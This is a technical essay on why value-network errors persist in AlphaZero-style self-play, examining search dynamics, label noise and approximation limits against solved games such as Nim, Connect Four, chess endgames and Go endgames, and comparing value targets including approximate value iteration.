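The average label has the right sign only if Black finds each move more than about 87% of the time. The table treats the five moves as independent, which is probably too pessimistic for a program that searches, because a search that finds the first move by calculating the whole line will usually find the rest. That assumption fits refutations that are too long for the search, where Black has to play the first moves before the search can show their purpose.

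### How a rare move grows or fades

These chances change during training, because the policy network learns from the search's visit counts. Suppose the refutation depends on one unlikely move with a prior of 0.1%, and that in each round the move's share of search visits is 1.5 times its prior. If the network copies that share exactly, the prior rises to 0.76% after five rounds, 5.8% after ten and 44% after fifteen, and passes 50% in the sixteenth. If the factor is 0.9 instead, the prior falls below 0.02% after sixteen rounds.

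So a lot depends on whether the factor is above or below 1. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derive a formula that the visit shares approximately follow:

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c_{\text{puct}}\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

Here $P$ is the prior and $Q$ is the average value, as in AlphaZero's search formula. $N$ is the total number of visits, $|A|$ is the number of legal moves, and the constant $\alpha$ makes the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains that all moves have the same search score at these shares.

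If the alternatives all have the same value $Q_0$ and the move's prior is very small, the formula gives a growth factor of about

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda - (Q - Q_0)}$$

as long as the move's advantage $Q - Q_0$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With 800 visits, 100 legal moves and $c_{\text{puct}} = 1.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.035. A factor of 1.5 then requires an advantage of only 0.012, and a factor of 0.9 means that the move looks 0.004 worse than the alternatives. A value network can easily be wrong by that much, so a small misjudgment can decide whether the refutation spreads or dies out.

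A move's share of visits grows much faster when its advantage is clear. If the search rates the move 0.5 above the alternatives, the formula gives it about 93% of the visits in a single round, even from a prior of 0.1%. The slow growth over sixteen rounds therefore applies to a refutation that the search rates only slightly above the alternatives. With a constant advantage of 0.012, the share would take 18 rounds to pass one half, because the factor shrinks as the share grows.

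A real search also makes a whole number of visits to each move. A 0.1% share of 800 visits is less than one visit, so many searches will skip the move. Grill and colleagues point out that the policy target improves only for moves the search has visited at least once. Skipping is more likely when the search has fewer visits to allocate. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that small searches which mostly repeat the network's preferences may produce many positions but little new information about the policy. A low prior can also keep a wrong value from being corrected, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports for a trained Go program.

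### When correct labels are not enough

So far the labels for X have been misleading. But the network can also get X wrong when every label is correct. Suppose it cannot tell X from 999 other positions that White really has won, and all 1,000 appear equally often. It has to give them all the same value, and the best one is the average label:

$$\frac{999 \times (+1) + 1 \times (-1)}{1000} = +0.998$$

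The prediction for X is wrong by almost 2, the largest possible error, but the average squared error over the whole group is only 0.004. Learning to recognise X would reduce the network's loss by at most that much, so training puts little pressure on the network to do so, especially if errors elsewhere are larger.

A table could fit the same labels because it can store −1 for X and +1 for the rest. A network might also fit them if it had more capacity, or input features that made X easier to distinguish from the rest.

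### Three causes of locked-in errors

In this model, an error can survive further training in three ways. With missing data, the games rarely or never reach X. With false confirmation, the games reach X but Black misses the refutation, so the labels are wrong. With approximation error, the labels are right, but the network cannot fit them at X without making its predictions worse elsewhere. Value iteration with a full table avoids all three problems.

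Without training data at X, the network's output there depends on what it has learned from other positions. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compared an AlphaZero network's values with the true values in a game small enough to enumerate, and found the largest errors in states that training had visited rarely or never. To correct such an error, the program has to play games from X or from positions that lead to it, which is enough if Black can find the refutation once X is on the board.

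More games from X between the same two players do not help against false confirmation. At $q$ = 1%, a million extra games only make the estimate of +0.98 more precise. DisCor's weighting would probably not help either, because it relies on gaps between labels and predictions, which agree here. The program needs a deeper search or a different opponent that finds the refutation, or else labels from a solver.

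In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four and checked its self-play games with a perfect solver. The program repeatedly gave up winning positions. A player can lose the same advantage twice only if the opponent gives it back in between, so the final result of such a game may be a poor guide to who was winning earlier.

Correcting an approximation error requires more network capacity, more informative inputs or a much larger share of training data from positions like X. Better opponents are not enough, because the labels are already correct. During play, search can compensate for the error if it reaches positions a few moves later that the network evaluates correctly. Black may then choose the right move even though the network's direct evaluation of X remains wrong.

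Someone who can solve X and inspect the training data can tell these causes apart. If positions like X are almost absent, the cause is missing data. If they are common but their average label is far from the true value, the games falsely confirm the error. If the labels are right and the prediction is still wrong, the cause is the network or its training.

When an error has several causes, fixing one may change very little. Suppose the network cannot distinguish X from the 999 won positions, and Black finds the refutation in only 1% of games from X. The average label for the group is then +0.99998. Raising Black's success rate to 100% lowers the prediction only to +0.998. An observer might conclude that the refutation data had no effect, although correcting the error requires both those data and a network that can distinguish X from the won positions.

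### What root noise and random moves can do

Noise in the root priors and random choice of moves keep self-play from repeating the same games. Both can help with missing data and some cases of false confirmation.

For Go, Silver and colleagues drew the noise from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities, with a parameter of 0.03, which is small enough to concentrate the noise on a few moves in each search. Suppose a position has 100 legal moves, the refuting move has a prior of 0.1%, and the noise has a weight of one quarter, as in AlphaGo Zero. In roughly one search in 20, the noise raises the move's prior by at least one percentage point. With a prior of 1.1%, the move gets about nine of 800 visits if the search rates it about as highly as the alternatives, but perhaps only one if the network rates it clearly worse.

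Averaged over all searches, the noise raises the prior from 0.1% to about 0.33%. If the search gives the move a share of visits equal to its prior and the program chooses in proportion to visits, Black plays it about once in 300 games from X instead of once in 1,000. AlphaGo Zero stopped choosing at random after move 30, so after that it would never play a move with a small share of the visits.

This is useful when the refutation has one surprising move and the search can find the rest. Black wins each time it tries the move, so the value network learns that the resulting position is good for Black. Searches from X then give the move a higher value, and its share can grow quickly.

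If a refutation instead needs five surprising moves, each with an average chance of 0.33%, and the search adds nothing, Black plays all five in fewer than one game in two trillion, whereas AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go. AlphaZero also adds the noise only at the root, so the noise doesn't help White's search find Black's reply when White is considering entering X.

Partial attempts at the refutation can even strengthen the error. Suppose Black randomly plays the first of five necessary moves, then finds each of the other four with probability 0.2. Black wins an average of one in 625 such games and loses the rest, so the average label after the first move is −0.997 for Black. The program has explored the right move, but the results make it look like a losing one.

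More randomness would increase the number of attempts, but it would also cause more blunders, and each blunder would affect the labels of all earlier positions in that game. Randomness also does little to reduce approximation error. Even if exploration made X ten times as common in the group of 1,000 positions, and Black found the refutation every time, the network's best prediction would fall only from +0.998 to +0.980.

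## Trained networks checked against solved games

Test games between versions of the same program may not reveal an error that all of them share. In a solved game, researchers can detect such errors by comparing the network's evaluations with the true values, which are known independently from exact calculation.

Nobody has solved chess or Go as a whole, because their openings and middle games are much too complicated, according to a talk by the University of Alberta games group (2024). These checks therefore use small games or the last stage of large ones. One such check produced a surprise in 2002, when Romein and Bal analysed Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, with a database of perfect play. According to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), the top two programs played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, although people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

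*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes two levels of mastery, champion and expert. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game towards familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. AlphaZero-style training aims to produce a champion, which can keep a value error in any position it never has to enter.

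### Perfect play with wrong values

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, a team at Cornell University trained AlphaZero networks on 500,000 games, with 25 visits per move. The program soon played perfectly, which means drawing against a perfect opponent.

The team then measured the squared error between the value network's output and the true value at every legal position. This error runs from 0 to 4. An error above 1 means the network predicted the wrong winner, since the error in a drawn position cannot exceed 1. Despite the perfect play, there was one cluster of errors above 1 and another above 3.5. At 3.5, the network gives a won position a value of about −0.87, close to the −1 of a lost position.

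The errors were worst in rarely visited positions, where the policy network sometimes chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. This can happen because the training loss has no term that makes the two outputs agree. The contradiction does no harm during play, because the policy network directs the search to the winning move, which ends the game. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes such failures as disguised by search.

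A control experiment suggests that missing data was the main cause. When the team started each training game from a random legal position, errors above 3 disappeared. The network could evidently represent the right values, and self-play could label the missing positions adequately once they appeared in the games. Random starts are easy in tic-tac-toe, but the team notes that they do not scale to more complex games.

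Their proposed repair, VISA-VIS, has two parts. The first, value-informed selection (VIS), changes how the program chooses moves during training. At random, it sometimes ignores the search and uses the value network's ratings of the positions one move ahead:

$$\pi_v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and $v(s_a)$ is its value for the player making the move. A move rated +1 is only about seven times as likely to be chosen as one rated −1, so VIS also sends games into positions that the search would have avoided.

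The second part, value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA), adds training data by generating a self-play position's rotations, its mirror images and the version with the two players' pieces swapped, which reverses the result. The value network rates them all, and the program stores the original together with the version whose rating differs most from the original's. If the network correctly rates a position as won but its mirror image as lost, VISA adds the mirror image to the training data with the right label.

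In tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS had errors above 3 in only 0.6% of positions, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. Average generalization error fell from 1.44 to 0.64.

For tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-4 board and for Connect Four, the team could not check every position, so they searched for errors. They had a trained program play itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move its search gave the lowest probability, and collected the endgame positions where its squared value error exceeded 1. They found 10,241 such positions on the 4-by-4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. Training had used 1.75 million games with 25 visits per move for 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, and 7.5 million games with 50 visits per move for Connect Four.

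| Game | Measure on the collected positions | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | Average squared value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | Policy-value misalignment | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | Average squared value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four | Policy-value misalignment | 0.975 | 0.425 |

VISA-VIS improves on AlphaZero's value error, but probably by less than it appears, because the team selected positions that AlphaZero had misjudged, which favours any other network. VISA-VIS's average error of 1.29 is possible only if it still predicts the wrong winner in at least a tenth of the Connect Four positions.

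The misalignment score is harder to interpret. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's move probabilities $\pi_p$ and the value-based probabilities $\pi_v$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p\,\Vert\,\pi_v)=\sum_a \pi_p(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_p(a\mid s)}{\pi_v(a\mid s)}$$

Misalignment is zero when the policy and value networks agree, but a program that makes no errors can still score badly. On an empty tic-tac-toe board all nine moves lead to a draw, so a perfect value network gives each a probability of 1/9. A program that always opens in the centre also plays perfectly, yet it scores $\log 9$, or about 2.2. This may be why the version with random starts had worse misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero, even though its values were the most accurate.

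### Chess endgames

Tablebases list the result of perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces left. Programs compute them by working backwards from positions where the game is over, a method similar to value iteration. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) uses tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in endgames with three and four pieces. It tests an intermediate and a strong version, each with the policy network alone and with full search.

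Husna and Müller report that more training and deeper search both greatly increased the number of best moves. But in some positions the policy network alone suggested the right move, and adding a small search changed the choice to a wrong move.

In the search formula, a small value error can outweigh a good policy. Suppose the right move has a prior of two thirds and a wrong move one third, but the value network rates the positions after the wrong move 0.1 higher. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1.1$, the wrong move gets about 56 of 100 visits, so the program plays it. A deeper search may reach a checkmate or a clear draw and switch back to the right move.

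Haque's (2021) master's thesis, which has the same title, extended the comparison to five pieces. Some of those endgames were far too difficult for even the strongest network available at the time, even with deep search. A follow-up from the same group compared Leela with Stockfish, a chess program with a very different kind of network, and measured how much value each wrong move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. It concentrated on lopsided endgames where errors are more common, such as those in which Black has an extra pawn and White has a stronger extra piece.

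Zhou and Riis describe a failure with more pieces on the board, from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move. Leela's policy network assigned a probability of 16.5% to that move and 35.9% to a rook check. The value network rated the two moves almost equally, at 0.27 and 0.29. After more than a million visits, Leela had still not found the mate, but a conventional chess search would find it almost immediately.

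A wrong policy prior is much less dangerous when the values are right, as in another of their positions. The policy network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but the value network rated them at −0.63 and +0.81, so the search switched to the winning move within a few visits.

### Go endgames

Late in a game of Go, safe stones can divide the board into small areas that no longer affect one another. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and then work out the best order of play, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long. Husna and Müller used such a solver to check KataGo.

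Their hardest tests were 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so White loses the game by giving up even the smallest amount of territory. They also used modified versions of these problems with clearer borders between areas, 126 positions from games that the solver had played out perfectly, and 371 positions derived from a single problem, C.11.

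The weak network had 6 blocks of layers and the strong one had 18. The table gives the share of correct moves, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (22) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems (22) | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games (126) | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
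| Positions from C.11 (371) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are much easier. Many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two, and fewer points remain in dispute as a game goes on.

Husna and Müller then had the strong network play whole endgames against the solver, using 500 visits per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game positions and in all games from the C.11 set. The 90.8% is lower than the 98.3% in the table partly because a single mistake can lose a game. A program that finds a correct move 98.3% of the time would find six in a row about 90% of the time.

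Deeper search helped less than expected. As the search limit rose from 100 to 102,400 visits, the weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

The original problem C.3 has one winning move. KataGo suggested three different losing moves, depending on how long it searched, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to one of them. Its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, which corresponds to a value below −0.2 in a position whose true value is +1.

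In the modified version of C.11, KataGo made the opposite error. It estimated a high chance of winning for both winning and losing moves. It chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. When the value estimates don't separate good moves from bad ones, extra visits can change the chosen move without improving it.

Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors, narrow strips of empty points that a player can enter from one end. Several corridors may be worth almost the same, and KataGo often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. Husna and Müller did not establish why, but ordinary games may contain too few positions in which half a point depends on comparing several corridors. Game results also provide little training signal for ranking moves when several of them win. In C.11 positions where one move was clearly the most valuable,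 the strong network with 100 visits always found a winning move but found the most valuable one in only 73.8% of positions.

### Nim

Solved positions cover only a small part of chess and Go, but Nim has a rule that gives the true value of every position. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning the same moves are available whichever player's turn it is.

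To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. If any count is odd, the player to move can win by making all of them even. Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd. Removing two counters from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5 and makes every column even. Any move by the opponent then makes at least one column odd, and the first player can make them all even again. This continues until no counters remain.

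The rule depends on parity, whether a number is odd or even. In the simplest case, every heap has one counter, and the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd. Someone who sees 99 of 100 heaps, but doesn't know whether the last one is empty, can't tell who is winning. In Go, seeing most of the board is usually enough to get a good idea of who is ahead. Networks learn easily from partial clues of that kind, which are missing in parity problems.

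Self-play makes the task harder because early games are full of blunders. Suppose the player with a winning position throws it away a quarter of the time, and has to choose correctly on eight turns before the game ends. Each blunder hands the win to the other side. The final result then matches the true value of the starting position in a share of games equal to

$$\frac{1+(1-2\times 0.25)^8}{2}\approx 0.502$$

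Such a label is barely more accurate than a random guess. In many games a network can average noisy labels over similar positions, but in Nim adding or removing a single counter can change the winner, so averaging mixes wins with losses. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than chance at predicting the parity of even moderately long strings of ones and zeros.

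They trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of five, six and seven heaps, with 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on counters in successive heaps at the start. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input as a sequence. The last column of the table follows from the rule above, not from their results.

| Heaps | Positions | Visits per move | Value network picks the right winner | Positions won for the player to move |
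|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis conclude that on seven heaps the value network does no better than guessing. The last column makes that result look worse, but it also weakens the good result on five heaps. For any sizes of the four smaller heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the largest heap makes every binary column even. So one position in ten is lost for the player to move, and a network that called every position a win would score 90%. On seven heaps, that same answer would score about 94% on a uniform random sample. The network probably didn't learn even this shortcut from self-play, because each game labels about half its positions as wins and half as losses.

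A five-heap position shows how an error can persist through search. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven counters from the largest heap, but the policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rated taking eight as a loss, at −0.99, yet the search still did not find the winning move. The search shares that Zhou and Riis report for the winning move work out to one visit in the first 64, still only one after 65,536, and about nine after 4.2 million.

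The search did better on a six-heap position. The policy network gave higher priors to four losing moves, but favoured them less strongly, and the winning move's share rose from 0.29% at 1,024 visits to 53.7% at 65,536 and 99.1% at 4.2 million. From the seven-heap starting position, where the priors were nearly uniform and all the values were close to zero, the search had not identified any of the three winning moves after 4.2 million visits.

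### Disagreement about the cause and the remedy

Zhou and Riis mainly blame the network's difficulty with parity, and they support this with two controls on the five-heap board. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's. In the second, they kept the network but gave each player separate heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The policy network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

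The first control is good evidence about the policy but not about the value. The value table ended up about as accurate as the value network. Zhou and Riis suggest that values are easier to generalize than policies. But a table can easily represent parity, so its errors must come from wrong labels or from positions that training had not visited often enough. Those causes may also limit the value network on this board.

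Besides changing parity, the second control makes self-play results much more reliable, because with separate heaps a player who is several counters ahead can waste one and still win. The quick success could therefore come from more accurate training labels as well as from a simpler rule.

The journal *Machine Learning* published the Nim paper in 2026. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis concludes that strong performance does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) opens its account of the research with Go positions that defeat strong programs but not relative beginners. It is fair to compare the blind spots in the two games, but the Nim experiments are weak evidence about what causes them in Go, where winning does not usually depend on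 parity.

As a remedy, Riis has also proposed showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that sees both can learn to undo the opponent's change. Suppose the program leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. In binary, 101 becomes 010, which changes all three columns. To restore the balance, the program has to change all three columns in another heap, which it can do by reducing the 4 to 3 (100 to 011). The network only has to compare two heaps instead of counting across the whole board. But this works only if the previous position was balanced, so it helps a program that has played correctly so far more than one that meets an arbitrary position.

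Kong and colleagues tested the idea in Chomp, another impartial game, in which players take turns biting pieces from a chocolate bar and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. On rectangular boards, showing the network several positions did not by itself produce perfect play. Training the policy partly on moves from an exact solver worked better. The program then matched the solver throughout full games on a 10-by-11 board and came close on a 9-by-10 board. Adding solver moves also delayed the program's first mistake in Connect Four but did not make its play perfect.

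Solver labels avoid the errors of self-play, but they are available only for games that someone has solved. Zhou and Riis suggest, but did not test, combining networks with a separate module for logical rules or letting the program use a calculation during play.

### Whether more training would have helped

To show that further training won't correct an error, researchers need to find it at several points in a training run and again after much more training. Most of these studies test networks at one or two points.

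Haque and colleagues found that a strong version of Leela made fewer wrong moves than an intermediate one, so training was still removing errors between those two points. However, they counted only wrong moves, and a value network can improve or get worse without changing the chosen move. Husna and Müller's two KataGo networks differ in size as well as in training, so training alone cannot be assumed to explain the gap between them. The Cornell team stopped its runs after a fixed number of games. Positions that a perfect player avoids would probably remain rare in longer runs too, but the team did not test this.

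Zhou and Riis tracked value accuracy throughout training. In seven-heap Nim it stayed near 50%, even though the program's rating against its earlier versions rose until about round 420. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a locked-in error. But the run was short for a game with 645,120 positions. It lasted about 500 rounds, apparently of 100 games each, or about 50,000 games. The Cornell team used ten times as many for tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 positions.

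## Experiments that change the value target

The programs in the tic-tac-toe and Nim experiments trained their value networks on the results of their own games. When neither player finds the refutation, the result supports the wrong value. A different value target might remove this error, but it might also repeat the error because most alternatives rely on the network's own evaluations.

### Six labels for one position

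An invented position shows how far the labels can differ. All values are from Black's point of view. Black can play A, B or C, and only B wins, so the true value is +1. The value network already rates the position after B as good for Black, but the policy network gives B a probability of only 0.1%.

| Move | Network's value after the move | Visits | Average value in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
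| A | +0.30 | 80 | +0.10 |
| B | +0.70 | 0 | none |
| C | −0.05 | 20 | 0.00 |

With such a low prior, B would not get its first visit until the search had made more than 8,000 visits. Black therefore plays A, and White goes on to win. The program could store any of these labels for the starting position:

| Label | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Game result | $z$ | −1 |
| Value at the search root | $\bar v=\sum_a N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)\,/\sum_a N(s,a)$ | +0.08 |
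| Average value of the best move | $\max_a Q(s,a)$ | +0.10 |
| Value at the end of the best line | $v(s_L)$ | +0.15 |
| One-step backup | $\max_a v(s_a)$ | +0.70 |
| Equal mixture of result and root value | $\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12\bar v$ | −0.46 |

$N$ and $Q$ are the search's visit counts and average values, and $v(s_a)$ is the network's value for the position after move $a$. The best line follows the most-visited move at every step until it leaves the tree, at a position $s_L$ whose network value is +0.15. If a move ends the game, the one-step backup uses the actual result for that move.

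The one-step backup comes closest to the true value because it compares every legal move, including the one the search never tried. It gives +0.70 each time the position appears in the data, whichever move Black then plays. The game result is −1 each time Black plays A and loses, so more such games strengthen the error.

The one-step backup loses this advantage if the network's value for the position after B is also wrong. If that value is −0.90, the label falls to +0.30, the value after A. As in value iteration, the correct value has to reach the later position before it can reach the earlier one.

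### Labels that leave out exploration

AlphaZero chooses some training moves at random, and the resulting mistakes affect the game results. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers argue in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* that this biases the value network, because the finished program will not play at random in a real match.

Their clearest example is a one-player game on a row of cells. In each cell the player can move right to the next cell, or end the game by moving up for a reward of 0 or down for a reward of −1. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 0.1, so the best strategy is always to move right.

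Suppose the reward is eight moves away and the program has a 2% chance of randomly moving down on each move. It reaches the end in about 85% of games, for an average result of 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15, or about −0.06. Moving up immediately gives 0. Training on game results therefore teaches the program to move up immediately, although it would earn 0.1 every time by heading for the reward without random moves.

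Willemsen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero that used tables instead of a network, with a row length of eight, 40,000 games and 100 visits per move. They compared four labels by counting how often the program trained with each one reached a cell near the reward.

| Label | Visits to the cell near the reward |
|---|---|
| Game result | 14 |
| Value at the search root | 43 |
| Average value of the best move | 106 |
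| Value at the end of the best line | 540 |

Only the program trained on the end of the best line preferred the right move in every cell. The root value did worse because it averages over all visits, including those the search spent exploring bad moves. The average value of the best move leaves out exploration at the first step but still includes it further down the tree.

The 2021 journal version of *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* distinguishes this permanent bias from the temporary bias of bootstrapping, which comes from the initial values. Bootstrapping errors fade in a table if the program keeps updating every entry, but a network can keep feeding an error shared across positions back into its own training labels.

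Willemsen and colleagues also trained networks on Connect Four and on a 6-by-6 version of Breakthrough, in which players race to get a piece across the board. All three search-based labels led to faster learning and stronger final play than game results. The researchers had tuned the exploration settings for the game-result label, so the tuning does not explain why that label did worse.

But the three search-based labels performed almost equally well. If exploratory moves were the main problem in these games, the label taken from the end of the best line should have performed clearly better. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that random variation in the labels may have mattered more. That would fit Trudeau and Bowling's complaint that game results provide too few independent value labels. The experiments measured playing strength, so we can't tell from them which value errors each label removed.

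Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) proposed the average value of the best move as a value target in *A0C*, which adapted AlphaZero to tasks with a continuous range of actions. Their searches were small, so exploratory visits made up a substantial share of the total and would have distorted an average over all visits. Their program learned to swing a pendulum upright, but they did not train a version on complete returns for comparison.

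None of these labels helps much in the invented position with moves A, B and C. They remove the effect of exploratory moves when the search already prefers the right move, but in this position the search prefers A and never visits B, so even its best line gives a label of only +0.15.

### Training without tree search

Boige and colleagues tested the one-step backup against AlphaZero in games with known true values. Their method, approximate value iteration (AVI), has no policy network and does no tree search during training. At each position it evaluates the result of every legal move and stores

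$$y(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)-\gamma V_{\bar\theta}(f(s,a))\right]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the result if move $a$ ends the game and 0 otherwise. $\bar\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, which stay fixed while the program collects data. The minus sign is needed because $V$ gives the value for the player whose turn it is, who is the opponent after move $a$. In Connect Four and Hex, the program played the best move by this calculation 70% of the time and a random move otherwise.

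There was good reason to expect that AVI's value estimates might grow without limit, because it combines a function approximator, bootstrapping and data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad".

Boige and colleagues used the same network body and the same number of training positions and updates for AVI and AlphaZero. They trained AVI 20 times on Connect Four and 20 times on 7-by-7 Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. They trained AlphaZero five times with each of five search limits, from 32 to 512 visits per move. Each run made 2.4 million updates. Based on their settings, that is roughly 150 million positions, or at most one in 30,000 of the positions in Connect Four.

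Perfect solvers supplied the true values of 1,500 Connect Four positions and 445 Hex positions from random play. The main measure was the average absolute difference between the network's value and the true value. AVI had a lower error than AlphaZero in both games, and the gap grew during training. More search improved AlphaZero's values, but AVI was still more accurate even when AlphaZero used 512 visits. None of AVI's 40 runs diverged.

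Boige and colleagues also played AVI against AlphaZero, with AVI looking only one move ahead and AlphaZero using 512 visits. AVI played each opening from both sides. They scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Game | AVI's average score | 95% confidence interval | Most network evaluations AVI needs for a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | −0.09 | ±0.04 | 7 |
| Hex, 7-by-7 | +0.38 | ±0.09 | 49 |

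AVI was slightly weaker in Connect Four but clearly stronger in Hex, where it won about 69% of games (a score of +0.38).

These results leave open whether AlphaZero's values were worse for play or whether its policy network held more of what it had learned. To find out, Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's policy network and search but replaced its value network with AVI's. Against a perfect opponent, the combined program spoiled fewer openings at every search limit they tested, in both games. In Connect Four, they also removed the policy network and ran an ordinary fixed-depth search. Deeper search improved play with both sets of values, but play was still much stronger with AVI's.

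AVI also had lower value errors in synthetic games, whose true values Boige and colleagues set while generating each game tree. They generated ten games of each of three shapes, ranging from 20 moves deep with two choices per move to five moves deep with 20 choices. The programs saw only the sequence of moves so far, so they couldn't rely on patterns on a board. AVI's advantage in choosing moves was smaller in the deep, narrow trees, because tree search could make up for inaccurate values.

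Boige and colleagues checked whether their AlphaZero program was unusually weak by evaluating an independent Connect Four program trained with the software library AlphaZero.jl. That program performed about as well as their strongest AlphaZero version, although it used a different network and training procedure.

### Larger games

No practical solver exists for Othello or 9-by-9 Go, so Boige and colleagues used MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program, as the opponent in those games. They trained AVI five times on each game with the same network design as MiniZero and reduced the share of random moves to 15%.

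AVI improved steadily but remained weaker than MiniZero using 200 visits per move. This is a fairly harsh test because AVI looks only one move ahead and can't search promising lines further. When Boige and colleagues used AVI's values in MiniZero's search, the combined program beat the original MiniZero at the same number of visits.

The swap is good evidence that AVI's values are useful in these larger games. It is weaker evidence about the label itself, because MiniZero was trained separately and Boige and colleagues matched only the network design. A match also can't show how far either set of values is from the true ones. The experiments did not include chess or 19-by-19 Go.

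### Why bootstrapping did not ruin the values

The accuracy of AVI's values is strong evidence that bootstrapping alone isn't enough to make value errors persist. AVI bootstraps from the next position, while AlphaZero's labels come from finished games, so if bootstrapping were enough, AVI should have done worse than AlphaZero.

The label may not have caused the whole improvement, because AVI also chooses moves differently and trains no policy network. A more direct test would train two networks on the same positions, one with game results as labels and the other with one-step backups.

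Still, the label and the random moves probably work well together. With 30% random moves, only about 3% of games go ten more moves without a random one, so the final result is weak evidence of the current position's value. Later moves don't affect a one-step label, so AVI can explore much more than AlphaZero without making its labels worse. This exploration may also help it avoid the failure that Kumar and colleagues found in small grid worlds, where bootstrapped values went wrong when the data concentrated on the current policy's usual moves.

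The difference between training on game results and training on one-step backups is large when a refutation takes several moves. Suppose Black needs five unlikely moves in a row, and the fifth wins immediately. If the labels are game results, the average label at the start favours Black only if Black completes the refutation in more than half of the games. With one-step backups, the position before the fifth move gets the correct label as soon as it appears in the data, even if Black then misses the win. Once the network has learned that value, the position before the fourth move can get the correct label too, and so on back to the start.

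But self-play has to reach those positions first. In Connect Four, with seven legal moves and 30% random play, the program plays any given move it does not prefer about 4.3% of the time. If White gives the expected replies, Black plays the first four moves of the refutation in about one game in 300,000. With 361 legal moves, as on an empty 19-by-19 Go board, and 15% random play, Black would play four such moves in about one game in 34 trillion. The network would then have to learn the final move from similar positions. Boige and colleagues acknowledge that their random exploration could miss rare strategies.

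The way players alternate may also explain AVI's stability. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is +0.2 three times out of four and −0.2 otherwise, so it averages +0.10. In a one-player task, this excess can build up as it passes from each position to the one before it.

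In a two-player game, the value changes sign at each move. If a position looks 0.10 too good for White, the position before it, where Black moves, looks 0.10 too bad for Black. But Black chooses the move with the highest estimate, which pushes Black's value back up, so the errors may partly cancel. Boige and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

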